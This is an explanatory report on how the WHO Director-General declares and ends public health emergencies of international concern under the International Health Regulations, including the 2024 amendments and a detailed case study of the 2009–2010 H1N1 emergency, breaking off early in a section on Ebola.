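# The WHO's authority to declare and end public health emergencies of international concern

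## The law: who declares an international health emergency and who ends it

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is a formal alert under international health law. The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) declares one when an outbreak or similar event threatens to cross borders, and later decides when it is over. A committee of outside experts advises on both decisions. Directors-General have declared nine since the present rules took effect in 2007, first for H1N1 influenza in 2009 and most recently for Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda in May 2026. Proposals to give one international body the sole right, for a limited time, to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems would also need an official with the power to declare that period over.

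WHO is the health agency of the United Nations. Its member states, 194 of them before the disputed departures of the United States and Argentina, meet every year as the World Health Assembly, which appoints the Director-General and adopts the organisation's rules. Under Article 21 of WHO's Constitution, the Assembly can adopt regulations against the international spread of disease. These take effect automatically for every member that does not reject them by a deadline, whereas a treaty normally binds only the states that ratify it. The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the main example of such regulations.

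The first version, from 1951, covered six diseases. By the 1980s only cholera, plague and yellow fever remained on the list, and WHO depended on governments to report them. The Assembly agreed in 1995 that the rules needed revision, but the work moved slowly until 2003, when severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new lung disease, spread from southern China through Hong Kong to more than two dozen countries. About 8,000 people fell ill and nearly 800 died. SARS was not on the list, so China had no duty under the Regulations to report it. When WHO advised travellers to stay away from Hong Kong and later Toronto, it had no basis in the Regulations for doing so. The Assembly adopted a rewritten text in May 2005. The new text replaced the list with a duty to report any sufficiently serious event, whatever its cause, let WHO use information from sources other than governments, and gave the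 Director-General the power to declare a PHEIC.

### What counts as an emergency

Article 1 of the IHR sets three conditions for a PHEIC. The event must be extraordinary, it must endanger people in other states because disease could cross borders, and it must at least potentially call for governments to coordinate what they do about it. The definition also requires a formal determination, under the Regulations, that the event meets these conditions. The Regulations do not define "extraordinary", set a threshold of cases or deaths, or specify how large the risk to other states must be. "Disease" covers illness of any origin, so a chemical leak or a radiation accident could qualify. An outbreak that meets the other criteria legally becomes a PHEIC only once that determination is made.

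A higher level has existed since 19 September 2025, when amendments that the Assembly had adopted on 1 June 2024 took effect. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC that arises from a communicable disease and meets four more conditions, all of them together:

- The disease has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
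- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and societies.

Because a high risk is enough to meet the first three conditions, the Director-General could declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals fill. The last condition is stricter than the matching one for a PHEIC, which need only potentially require an international response. The negotiators also considered and rejected an intermediate alert below the level of a PHEIC.

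The health lawyers Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, call the 2024 amendments the most significant reform of the Regulations since the revision that followed SARS. That is true of the provisions on equity and access to medicines. The changes to the rules on declaring and ending emergencies are smaller, but the one on ending them is important.

### How WHO learns of an event

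Information normally starts with the affected state, meaning the state in whose territory the event is occurring. Annex 2 of the IHR gives its officials four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

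If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent report, so WHO should be notified within three days of the report reaching them. A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from wild virus or a new subtype of influenza in humans must be notified without going through the questions. The threshold is deliberately low. A cluster of unexplained pneumonia in a city with a large airport would probably meet it within a day, and most events that meet it never become a PHEIC.

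The fourth question points to an incentive not to report. A state that reports an outbreak may find other governments closing their borders to its people and goods, and critics from developing countries complain that the 2005 text gave such a state little in return, with no assured access to vaccines or money. WHO may therefore also take up reports from other sources. It must then ask the affected state to verify them, and the state has 24 hours to give a first reply and whatever information it has. If the state refuses WHO's offer to help assess the event, WHO should share what it knows with other governments where the size of the risk justifies this. Otherwise, WHO generally does not circulate a state's notification widely until one of several conditions is met, such as the declaration of a PHEIC.

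### From a report to a declaration

Article 12 gives the decision to the Director-General alone. If the Director-General provisionally thinks that a PHEIC is occurring, he or she must consult the affected state about this view, and the next step depends on whether the state agrees.

If the state agrees that the event is a PHEIC, Article 12(2) directs the Director-General to seek the Emergency Committee's views on appropriate temporary recommendations, the advice to governments that goes with a declaration. If the two sides reach no consensus within 48 hours, Article 12(3) sends the question of whether the event is a PHEIC through the procedure of Article 49, in which the committee gives its view and the Director-General decides. An objecting state can thus force a committee meeting on the question, but it has no veto. The 48-hour limit applies to the consultation and sets no deadline for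 the decision that follows.

The Emergency Committee has no permanent membership. The Director-General appoints a roster of experts, including one at the request of each state party, and then selects members from it whose expertise fits the event, with due regard for geographical balance. At least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected state. The Director-General also decides how long members serve, sets the agenda, supplies the information and any draft recommendations, and may add technical advisers. The members elect their own chair. The Director-General must invite the affected state to present its views to the committee and must notify it of the date and agenda. The state may not ask for a postponement to prepare.

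After the meeting, the committee writes a brief summary report. The Regulations set no voting rule for the committee and make no provision for a minority opinion. By contrast, the Review Committee, a separate expert body that advises on longer-term recommendations and on the working of the IHR, decides by a majority of those present and voting, and any member who disagrees may attach reasons to its report. An Emergency Committee can work faster without such rules, and it can meet by telephone or by exchange of messages. However, the public record is less detailed, because the committee does not have to disclose how its members divided.

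The committee's views then go to the Director-General, who, in the words of Article 49(5), "shall make the final determination". Under Article 12(4) the Director-General must consider five things:

- the information from the affected state
- the Annex 2 questions
- the committee's advice
- scientific principles and the available evidence
- an assessment of the risks to human health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic

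The Director-General must consider all five, but none of them is decisive. If the event is a PHEIC, the Director-General must consider the same matters again and decide whether it is also a pandemic emergency. The Director-General sends the decision to all states parties, together with the committee's views and the names of its members, and afterwards makes it public. The duty to name the members was added in 2024.

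### From an emergency to its end

To end an emergency under Article 12(5), the Director-General consults the affected states and considers the same matters as when declaring one, except for the Annex 2 questions, which are used only to identify a possible emergency. If the Director-General considers that the emergency has ended "because it no longer meets the relevant definition in Article 1", a decision must follow under Article 49. The Director-General convenes a committee, invites the affected states to speak, receives the committee's views and makes the final decision.

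The test in that clause is new. Under the 2005 wording, the Director-General only had to consider the emergency over after consulting the affected state, and the Regulations gave no standard for judging whether it was. All the terminations from H1N1 in 2010 to mpox in early September 2025 fell under that wording.

The new wording leaves the Director-General to judge when a PHEIC ends, and could support an early ending or a late one. A PHEIC must be extraordinary, threaten other states and at least potentially require a coordinated response. It stops meeting the definition as soon as any one of these conditions fails, so the Director-General does not have to find that the disease has gone. An epidemic that still kills many people may have become ordinary, or governments may be able to handle it separately. But the word "potentially" could delay an ending. A Director-General who relies on the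 lack of any need for coordination must conclude that no such need is even in prospect, and a cautious official may put that off while cases continue.

A state where the event has occurred can also start the process. Under Article 49(7), it may propose to the Director-General that the emergency, the recommendations, or both should end, and it may present its case to the committee. The Director-General may refuse. A country that suffers only side effects of the emergency, such as lost trade, has no equivalent right, and the committee gives its views only when the Director-General requests them.

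### Where the two procedures differ

The rules for ending an emergency are in one respect more demanding than the rules for declaring one. When the affected state agrees to a declaration, Article 12(2) provides for the committee to give its views only on the recommendations. Every termination must go through the Article 49 procedure, even when the Director-General and all the affected states agree that the emergency is over.

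Other provisions make this reading less certain. Article 12(4) lists the committee's advice among the matters the Director-General must consider in determining whether an event is a PHEIC, with no exception for cases where the affected state agrees. Article 48 also gives the committee the task of advising on that question. A lawyer could argue from these provisions that the committee must always advise first. But that would make Article 12(3), which sends disagreements to the committee, redundant, since agreed cases would go there as well. This second argument seems stronger, though the drafting is poor enough that neither is unreasonable. The question arose in practice in May 2026, when the Director-General declared the Ebola emergency in Congo and Uganda before a committee had met.

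The Regulations do not explain this difference, but there is a plausible reason for it. Days matter at the start of an outbreak, and there is little need for debate when the government already agrees that there is an emergency. Ending an emergency too early may lead governments and donors to relax their efforts, so a second opinion is worth a short delay. It is doubtful how much protection the second opinion gives, because the Director-General chooses the advisers and can reject their advice.

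The regulations limit consultation about a declaration to 48 hours, but they set no time limit on the emergency itself and do not require the Director-General to review at fixed intervals whether it should continue.

### What expires, and what a declaration sets in motion

Temporary recommendations can expire while the PHEIC remains in force. The Director-General must issue them after a declaration, and they may range from screening travellers on departure to an explicit statement that no special measures are necessary. They lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them, for up to three months at a time, and they may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration. Because extensions go through the committee, it usually meets every few months while an emergency lasts, and the Director-General can ask it at the same meeting whether the emergency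 should end.

Article 15 allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations after an emergency has ended, to prevent a recurrence or detect one promptly. For risks that persist, Article 16 provides for standing recommendations, which do not require a PHEIC. The Director-General issues these after hearing the Review Committee and submits them to the next Assembly for its consideration. The Director-General can therefore end an emergency and still give governments guidance.

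Article 1 describes both kinds of recommendation as non-binding advice. The Director-General must not recommend measures that restrict traffic or intrude on people more than reasonably available alternatives would, and must now consider whether the necessary health products are available. Article 43 lets a state adopt stricter measures than WHO recommends if it bases them on scientific principles and the available evidence or information. A state whose measures refuse entry to travellers or goods, or delay them by more than a day, must inform WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons. WHO may ask the state to reconsider but cannot compel it to change its measures.

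A declaration has some legal effects, and the 2024 amendments increased them. During a PHEIC, Article 13 now requires WHO to work to remove barriers to timely and equitable access to vaccines, medicines and other health products, and the Director-General must assess and publish what is needed and what is available. Some of WHO's duties towards countries that still have the disease therefore end with the emergency, so those countries lose more from a termination than they did under the 2005 text. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the Assembly adopted in May 2025, has no procedure of its own for declaring an emergency and relies on the Director-General's determinations under Article 12.

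### What a state can do if it disagrees

Article 56, on disputes, offers little to a government that thinks the Director-General has declared an emergency wrongly or kept one going too long. Two states that disagree about the Regulations must first try to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means. They may then agree to refer it to the Director-General. Arbitration is compulsory only between states that have accepted it in advance by written declaration.

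A dispute between a state and WHO goes to the Health Assembly. The Regulations do not expressly empower the Assembly to annul or order a declaration, and because it ordinarily meets once a year, a short emergency could end before it convenes. Its leverage is political, since it appoints the Director-General and can amend the Regulations. The 2024 amendments created a committee of all states parties to oversee implementation, after the United States and the European Union had failed to win a stronger compliance body. Article 54 bis describes the committee as facilitative, consultative and non-punitive. No court or tribunal reviews the Director-General's judgement that an emergency exists or has ended.

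### Whom the rules bind in late 2026

The IHR have had 197 states parties since Palestine joined in December 2025, but they are not all bound by the same text. Amendments take effect automatically for every state that does not reject them in time, and a 2022 amendment cut the time for rejection from eighteen months to ten. Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines did so because parliament or the constitution required steps that the government could not finish by the deadline. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have refused for political reasons.

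A presentation from after Palestine's accession, WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization*, divides the parties as follows.

| Amendments in force | Number of states | States |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, 2022 and 2024 | 184 | All those not named below |
| 2014 and 2022 | 9 | Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, Philippines, United States |
| 2014 only | 4 | Iran, Netherlands, New Zealand, Slovakia |

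Germany is not among the nine, which suggests it had withdrawn its rejection by then. Nine is best read as a maximum, not a current count, because Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic and the Philippines had all tied their rejections to unfinished domestic procedures. The four states in the last row had rejected the 2022 amendment and so kept the longer timetable. The 2024 amendments were due to take effect for Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia on 19 September 2026, unless those states objected by March of that year. The Netherlands had already objected, pending approval by its parliament.

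A PHEIC declaration applies to all 197 parties because the concept dates from 2005. A pandemic emergency has no legal effect for a state that rejected the 2024 amendments. The rules for ending an emergency also differ. For most states, the Director-General must now find that the event no longer meets the definition. For states that rejected the amendments, the same decision still falls under the older rule, which has no such test.

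The United States set the reform in motion with its own package of proposals in January 2022 and then rejected the outcome. The Trump administration said the amendments violate American sovereignty, according to The Brussels Times' *USA rejects WHO amendments to combat pandemics*. Viviana Munoz Tellez of the South Centre, a policy organisation that speaks for developing countries, disagrees. In *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, Munoz Tellez (2025) argues that the amendments give WHO no power of enforcement and that its recommendations remain non-binding. She is right about the text. The new duties fall mainly on WHO, and those on states mostly come with qualifications about national law and available resources.

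It is less clear whether the United States is still a member of WHO. It gave notice of withdrawal on 22 January 2025, and a year later CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced that the process was complete, citing WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from political influence. WHO's Constitution has no withdrawal clause. Its drafters deliberately left one out so that membership would be universal, according to a report by the Director-General quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO*. The United States has a right to leave only because it reserved one when it joined in 1948, on condition that it give one year's notice and meet its financial obligations for the current fiscal year.

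The United States has not paid its dues. Just Security's legal analysis *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* puts the arrears at no less than $133 million in early 2026. It concludes that payment is a condition of leaving, so the United States remains a member, though an inactive one. In his report, the Director-General asked the member states whether the proviso makes withdrawal conditional on payment or merely leaves a debt behind. The Assembly of May 2026 gave at least an indirect answer. The United States stayed away for the first time, and the Assembly suspended its voting rights for 2027 over the unpaid dues, according to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*. The suspension implies that the United States is still a member, because only members have voting rights.

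Argentina has no special right to leave WHO. WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture* describes a compromise in which the Assembly took note of Argentina's notification of withdrawal, and Health Policy Watch's *WHO Assembly Declines Argentina's Withdrawal* adds that the Assembly did not formally recognise the departure.

Leaving WHO does not settle a country's position under the IHR, because states outside the organisation can be parties, as the Holy See is. The Regulations let a non-member that has joined them withdraw on six months' notice, but they contain no rule for a member that leaves the organisation. In its note of July 2025, the United States rejected only the amendments, using a right that Article 61 gives to parties. WHO counts the United States among the states bound by the text as it stood after 2022. On that view, the country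 still has to notify WHO of a dangerous outbreak within 24 hours, and the Director-General would still have to consult it before declaring an emergency there. The US government, which has withdrawn its staff and funding from WHO, may disagree.

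## H1N1 influenza, 2009–2010: an anonymous committee and ties to industry

Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, declared the first PHEIC in April 2009 for a new strain of influenza known as swine flu, and ended it in August 2010. By then far fewer people had died than some governments had forecast, and several countries held millions of surplus vaccine doses. Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger on the advice of experts with ties to the drug industry. WHO struggled to answer them, partly because it had kept the names of its Emergency Committee members secret.

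### From Mexico to the first declaration

In March 2009 Mexican health officials saw more respiratory illness than they expected at the end of an influenza season. By 6 April an outbreak in the pig-farming community of La Gloria had reached 444 cases among about 2,600 people. After working through the Annex 2 questions, Mexico told WHO's regional office on 12 April that the event might be a PHEIC. Meanwhile, American laboratories had found a new influenza virus, apparently from pigs, in two children in California. On 23 April, tests in Canada and the United States showed that the Mexican and Californian viruses were genetically identical.

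This account comes from WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of a Review Committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine. On 24 April Chan held a teleconference with Mexico's health ministry and WHO staff, and all agreed that the event might be a PHEIC. On one reading of Article 12, Mexico's agreement would have allowed her to declare an emergency without asking the Emergency Committee whether there was one, but she asked it anyway. The members met by telephone on 25 April, heard from Mexican and American officials, and agreed that a PHEIC was under way. Chan declared it the same day. Some accounts, including one passage of the Fineberg review, give 26 April, but Chan's own statement is dated 25 April.

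She first recommended that all countries look harder for unusual outbreaks of influenza-like illness and severe pneumonia. Two days later she advised governments not to close borders or restrict travel. Several ignored her and stopped flights to Mexico or banned pork from North America, although the virus does not spread through pork. One government ordered the slaughter of every pig in the country.

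### Influenza phases and vaccine contracts

WHO was running two alert systems. The PHEIC is a legal status under the IHR, and an event either has it or does not. The influenza phases, a six-step scale in WHO's pandemic planning guidance, had no basis in the Regulations. They described how far a new influenza virus had spread, so that governments would know when to activate their national plans. WHO posted a new edition of that guidance on 25 April 2009, the day the committee first met. That day the committee advised Chan to declare a PHEIC but leave the phase at 3.

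| Date | Chan's decision | Whom she consulted |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2009 | Declares a PHEIC, keeps phase 3 | Full committee |
| 27 April 2009 | Raises the phase to 4 | Full committee |
| 29 April 2009 | Raises the phase to 5 | Chair, vice-chair and rapporteur |
| 11 June 2009 | Raises the phase to 6, a pandemic | Full committee |
| 10 August 2010 | Ends the PHEIC and phase 6 | Full committee |

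Phase 5 meant that the virus was spreading between people in two countries of one WHO region, and phase 6 meant that it had become established in at least two regions. Neither phase depended on how ill people became. Two days before the move to phase 6, Keiji Fukuda, the WHO official in charge of the response, told reporters that the change would reflect wider spread, not greater severity.

The move to phase 6 was the step with commercial consequences. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), made up of national parliamentarians, appointed the British MP Paul Flynn to investigate the handling of the pandemic. His report, *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010), reported that several European governments had signed "sleeping contracts" with vaccine makers that would take effect when WHO declared a pandemic. Some were signed in 2006 and 2007, after a bird flu scare.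 *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), an investigation for the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, also found that the pandemic declaration triggered the contracts. The PHEIC had been in force for almost seven weeks when WHO declared the pandemic, and neither investigation linked any purchase to the PHEIC.

Governments had made their plans with the H5N1 bird flu virus in mind, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. Klaus Stöhr, who ran WHO's pandemic planning until 2007, said afterwards that the planning had always assumed a severe event. A government that tied its contract to phase 6 had therefore agreed to buy vaccine for a mild pandemic on the same terms as for a lethal one. That mistake was as much the governments' as WHO's, and it would have cost them money even if no adviser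 had been corrupted.

France ordered 94 million doses and later cancelled 50 million of them. By March 2010 it had vaccinated 5.7 million people. It was left with a bill of €365 million and 25 million doses close to expiry. Poland bought almost no vaccine. Its health minister, Ewa Kopacz, objected to prices two or three times those of seasonal vaccine and to the manufacturers' demand that the state accept responsibility for side effects.

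### The secret committee

While the Emergency Committee was active, WHO named only its chair, the Australian virologist John Mackenzie. The other members had signed confidentiality agreements and could not confirm that they were on it. WHO said it was protecting them from outside pressure. It normally named the members of its expert committees only after they had met. Many of those committees meet for a single day, but the H1N1 committee advised Chan for more than fifteen months.

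Cohen and Carter wrote to about 15 influenza specialists on the IHR roster to identify the committee's members, and confirmed three: Arnold Monto, John Wood and Masato Tashiro. Monto had received $3,000 in speaker's fees from GlaxoSmithKline, a maker of pandemic vaccine, in the last three quarters of 2009. Wood and Tashiro had no personal financial conflict, though Wood's institute, a British public body that tests vaccines, worked closely with manufacturers.

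WHO defended the secrecy as necessary to keep companies away from experts, but this defence was weak because WHO already published the names of its standing vaccine advisory group's members, along with summaries of their interests. David Salisbury, who chaired that group, said journalists had abused its members for decisions they had not made, because theirs were the only names available.

Mackenzie defended anonymity as essential. He had worked with WHO during SARS and had seen how companies and governments pressed its advisers. When the Fineberg review asked the committee whether WHO should disclose its members' names, eight of the 15 members and one adviser replied. Five of the nine were in favor, and four, including Mackenzie, were against.

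### Payments to the authors of earlier guidance

The best-documented payments went to experts who had written WHO guidance years before H1N1 appeared. In 2002, representatives of two manufacturers, Roche and Aventis Pasteur, took part in a WHO meeting in Geneva to prepare guidelines on vaccines and antiviral drugs in a pandemic. The guidelines, published in 2004, advised countries considering antivirals to stockpile them in advance because supplies were short. Fred Hayden, who wrote that part, confirmed to Cohen and Carter that Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consulting at the time. Monto wrote the part on vaccines, and the British specialist Karl Nicholson wrote a general chapter on pandemics. Both had disclosed drug company payments in medical journals.

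Similarly, the small print of an earlier WHO plan, from 1999, credited a collaboration with the European Scientific Working Group on Influenza but did not mention that Roche and other influenza drug manufacturers provided all of the group's funding.

None of these scientists seems to have hidden the payments. Hayden said participants in the 2002 meeting had filled in declarations of interest, and the BMJ's editorial on the investigation, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, acknowledged that most of the experts were open about their industry ties elsewhere. WHO was at fault for publishing the guidelines without disclosing the payments, a year after it adopted rules under which people with a conflict should normally stay out of the affected work. When Cohen and Carter asked for the declarations, Chan's office refused to release them.

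The payments mattered more because the evidence for the drugs was limited. Pekka Kurki, who helped assess Tamiflu for the European regulator, told Cohen and Carter that its effects were clear but not very impressive, and that the trials had not shown an effect on serious complications. Hayden was also a main author of a Roche-sponsored study claiming that the drug cut hospital admissions by 60%. Researchers at the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, later could not verify that figure.

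The 2004 guidelines encouraged governments to buy antivirals, but they did not determine when WHO would declare a pandemic. Monto, who wrote one part of them and later sat on the Emergency Committee, is the clearest link between the guidelines and the decisions of 2009. Cohen and Carter asked whether manufacturers had supporters on the committee who pressed for the declaration, but did not show that anyone had. Medical Xpress (2010) reported that their article suggested industry influence on WHO's advice without direct evidence.

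### The change to WHO's description of a pandemic

Until 4 May 2009, a page on WHO's website described an influenza pandemic as a worldwide epidemic with "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO then replaced those words with an explanation that a pandemic can be mild or severe. A WHO spokeswoman called the old wording an error, and WHO maintained that its actual definition had never changed. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and former member of PACE whose motion had prompted Flynn's inquiry, argued that WHO could declare the pandemic only because it had lowered the threshold.

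Wodarg was probably wrong about that. The PHEIC was already in force when the page changed, and declaring one does not require enormous numbers of deaths. Fineberg's committee found that WHO's official definition of a pandemic had depended only on spread. The 2005 guidance had also tied the top phase to transmission in the general population, with no minimum number of deaths. The committee traced the edit to a routine check, in which WHO's web manager noticed that the page used "pandemic" and "H5N1 pandemic" interchangeably.

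WHO still handled the change badly. It altered the text without notice or explanation, five weeks before declaring a pandemic, and was then slow to admit that the old page could have misled people. A health minister who had read the old page could reasonably have expected phase 6 to mean mass deaths. Flynn called the timing highly inappropriate even if WHO did not intend to speed up the declaration.

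### What the independent review found

Chan proposed a review in January 2010. That June, she told the BMJ, "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making" (Mara, 2010, *WHO’s Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*). On 24 June PACE endorsed Flynn's conclusions. PACE (2010) announced that there was overwhelming evidence that WHO had vastly overrated the pandemic's seriousness.

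The review was not fully independent of WHO. Chan had convened it under the IHR, and 13 of its original 29 members were on the IHR roster from which Emergency Committees are drawn. One of the original members was Mackenzie, whose Emergency Committee the review had to judge. He later resigned from the review, though he gave evidence to it. However, WHO gave Fineberg's committee access to its internal documents, and the committee heard testimony from witnesses including Flynn and the editor of the BMJ in sessions open to the press.

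The reviewers largely agreed with the critics about secrecy and conflicts of interest. They concluded that WHO should have named the committee from the outset and that WHO lacked adequate procedures for handling conflicts promptly. Five members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts. WHO judged none serious enough to exclude anyone, but it did not publish the interests or its judgement until the emergency was over. The reviewers also criticised Chan for consulting only the committee's three officers before raising the phase to 5. WHO took almost five months to answer the first accusations of industry influence, which surfaced in July 2009.

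The review committee rejected the accusation about motive after interviewing staff, advisers and company representatives and reading internal documents. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's advice or decisions. This finding has limits because people who had sold their influence would be unlikely to admit it in an interview, and only about half of the Emergency Committee answered the reviewers' questions.

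The timing of phase 6 is better evidence on whether industry influenced the decision. A committee that wanted to trigger the vaccine contracts had reason to move quickly, but WHO waited until the virus was plainly spreading in communities in several regions. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases. The pressure on record came from governments that wanted delay. Mackenzie testified that several had pleaded with WHO at the Assembly in May not to declare a pandemic without good evidence of sustained spread elsewhere. Flynn, who suspected industry influence, reported that China, Britain, Japan and about a dozen other countries had urged caution. Some members of the Emergency Committee told the Fineberg review that the declaration had come too late, and none of those who replied thought it premature.

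Experts who have worked with one another and with industry for years may still come to share the same assumptions. Flynn quoted Fineberg's own warning from 1978, after an earlier swine flu scare in the United States, that expert panels tend towards "group think" and overselling. Fineberg's committee attributed WHO's caution to public health officials' habit of preparing too much rather than too little. Both tendencies would lead WHO to err towards overreaction, even if nobody had taken a bribe.

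### How many people died

By late April 2010 countries had reported about 17,900 laboratory-confirmed deaths, which is a minimum because most people who die of influenza are never tested. In a WHO-sponsored modelling study published in 2013, Lone Simonsen and colleagues estimated that the virus caused between 123,000 and 203,000 respiratory deaths in the last nine months of 2009. A team led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had earlier estimated about 284,000 deaths over the first year, including deaths from heart disease.

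Those totals are in the range of an ordinary influenza season, but the victims were younger. In the United States, 87% of those who died were under 65. According to the Fineberg review, the risk of death there, compared with a typical season, was seven times as high for children and twelve times as high for working-age adults. The pandemic was considerably worse than seasonal influenza in years of life lost.

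The forecasts were much too high. In August 2009 a panel of scientists advising the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, about five times what later estimates showed. Britain's health department said that about 65,000 deaths could be expected, but it had recorded 360 by January 2010. WHO's statements were more measured. On 11 May 2009 WHO said on its website that the virus tended to cause very mild illness in otherwise healthy people outside Mexico, and Chan described the pandemic as moderate when she declared phase 6. But WHO also used an estimate of two billion likely cases, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer complained to Cohen and Carter that it kept this figure even after the southern hemisphere's winter had given reason to doubt it.

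Officials had some reason to fear a worse pandemic in the spring of 2009. Among 899 patients in Mexican hospitals between late March and the start of June, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of them died. Countries that wanted vaccine had to order it before anyone knew whether such figures were typical. The charge of exaggeration is fair for the forecasts and for an alert scale that left out severity. It is much weaker for the April declaration, because a new virus was spreading between people in two countries and killing young adults in one of them. That met the definition of a PHEIC, however many people the virus eventually killed.

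### Ending the emergency

The case for keeping the emergency open weakened during 2010. In January the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, the EU's disease agency, scaled down its crisis management. Flynn asked why WHO was keeping its highest alert, and Fukuda replied that it was too early to say the pandemic was over because Europe might see another wave. In February the committee softened its advice to governments from intensifying surveillance to maintaining it. When the members met at the start of June, the worst had probably passed in many parts of the world and the southern winter season had not begun early, but they still advised waiting.

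On 10 August the committee advised Chan to end the emergency, and she did so that day. A few countries still had intense epidemics, but the members judged that globally the virus was settling into a seasonal pattern and the situation was no longer an extraordinary event requiring immediate emergency action on an international scale. In effect, they asked whether the event still met the definition of a PHEIC, years before the 2024 amendments made that the test for ending one.

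Chan probably could have ended the emergency in June, and perhaps in the spring. The delay did not help the vaccine makers much, because governments were already cancelling orders, and the remaining recommendations involved little action. There were also reasons to wait. Influenza pandemics can return in waves, and the southern hemisphere's winter was the first chance to see how the virus behaved in a second season. WHO was also still coordinating donated vaccine, of which 78 million doses eventually went to 77 countries.

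WHO could have defended an earlier end to the PHEIC more easily if it had treated the PHEIC and the influenza phase as separate alerts. It could have ended the PHEIC once the event was no longer extraordinary and used the phase to describe the spread of the virus. Instead it tied the two together, and the press and governments paid far more attention to the word "pandemic" than to the legal status.

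WHO published the committee members' names and declared interests as the emergency ended. PACE reported Flynn's reaction that the 15 experts had got it wrong. Outsiders could check the advisers' interests only after the committee had given all of its advice, including its advice to end the emergency.

### Disclosure since 2010

The Fineberg review recommended that WHO publish the identity, background and relevant relationships of Emergency Committee members when proposing them, and let the public comment during a probationary period. It also called for a designated ethics officer, clear standards on which conflicts disqualify an expert, and an invitation to every member to take part in all major deliberations. The reviewers wanted the discussions to stay confidential so that members could speak frankly, and argued that this made openness about appointments more important. According to WHO's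 *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*, the Assembly urged member states in 2011 to support all 15 of the review's recommendations.

WHO now publishes the names of committee members while they serve. It did so voluntarily until the 2024 amendments required it. Members still declare their interests to WHO under its general rules for expert panels. WHO staff decide whether an interest is serious enough to limit a member's role, and the statement issued after a meeting usually reports whether they found a relevant conflict. The amended Regulations do not require WHO to publish the declarations or to allow a period for public comment, which would be hard to fit in when a committee has to meet within days.

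PACE had wanted stricter rules that would make every declaration of interests public and exclude anyone with a conflict from sensitive decisions. Nicholson made the usual objection that companies and the scientists who work with them hold some of the most relevant knowledge. Barbara Mintzes, a Canadian researcher on drug promotion, suggested to Cohen and Carter that WHO could consult such people without giving them a seat on the committee. WHO's present system allows this but leaves the choice to WHO. Anyone can now look up a member's record and object, which was impossible in 2009, but WHO still decides who is fit to advise it.

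WHO's interim guidance of 2013 also replaced the six phases with four broader ones and told governments to base their measures on their own risk assessments. The 2024 amendments gave "pandemic" a legal meaning for the first time by defining a "pandemic emergency", which depends on a disease's effects as well as its spread. H1N1 might have met that definition on the evidence available in June 2009, because a high risk of such effects is enough, but the Director-General would have had to give reasons beyond the number of regions affected.

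Fineberg's committee also asked why H1N1 was still the only PHEIC four years after the Regulations took effect. It thought cholera in Haiti and polio in central Asia, both in 2010, might have met the definition. It concluded that WHO had set a rather high threshold, probably because declaring an emergency took up so much of its staff and money.

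## Ebola in West Africa and eastern Congo, 2014–2020: late declarations

WHO's threshold for declaring an emergency was still high when Ebola reached West Africa. WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March 2014, but Chan did not declare a PHEIC until 8 August, when more than 900 people had died. When Ebola broke out in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, her successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, followed his committee's advice and declined to declare an emergency in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019. He declared one on 17 July 2019, almost a year after the outbreak came to light. In both epidemics, people at WHO or advising it feared that a declaration would lead other governments to close their borders and would damage the economies of countries that needed help.

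Ebola passes from person to person through blood and other body fluids, and the bodies of the dead are highly infectious. Some earlier outbreaks had killed up to 90% of patients, and in 2014 doctors had no licensed vaccine or treatment. They could stop an outbreak only by isolating the sick, burying the dead safely and tracing everyone who had been in contact with either. A small team of specialists can do this in a few villages, but an epidemic in several cities requires thousands of trained people.

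### Early warnings in West Africa

The first people fell ill in December 2013 in the forests of south-eastern Guinea, near the borders with Liberia and Sierra Leone. Doctors there had never seen Ebola, and its early symptoms resemble those of malaria and cholera. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) heard of a "mysterious disease" on 14 March 2014, and tests in Europe identified the virus a week later. The first public notice, in WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2014), reported 49 cases and 29 deaths.

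MSF's *Pushed to the Limit and Beyond* (2015) gives the organisation's own account of what followed. On 31 March 2014, MSF called the outbreak unprecedented because the cases were so scattered. One had appeared in the capital, Conakry, 650 kilometres from the town where MSF's teams had started work. WHO's chief spokesman objected the next day that the virus was behaving much as it had in earlier outbreaks.

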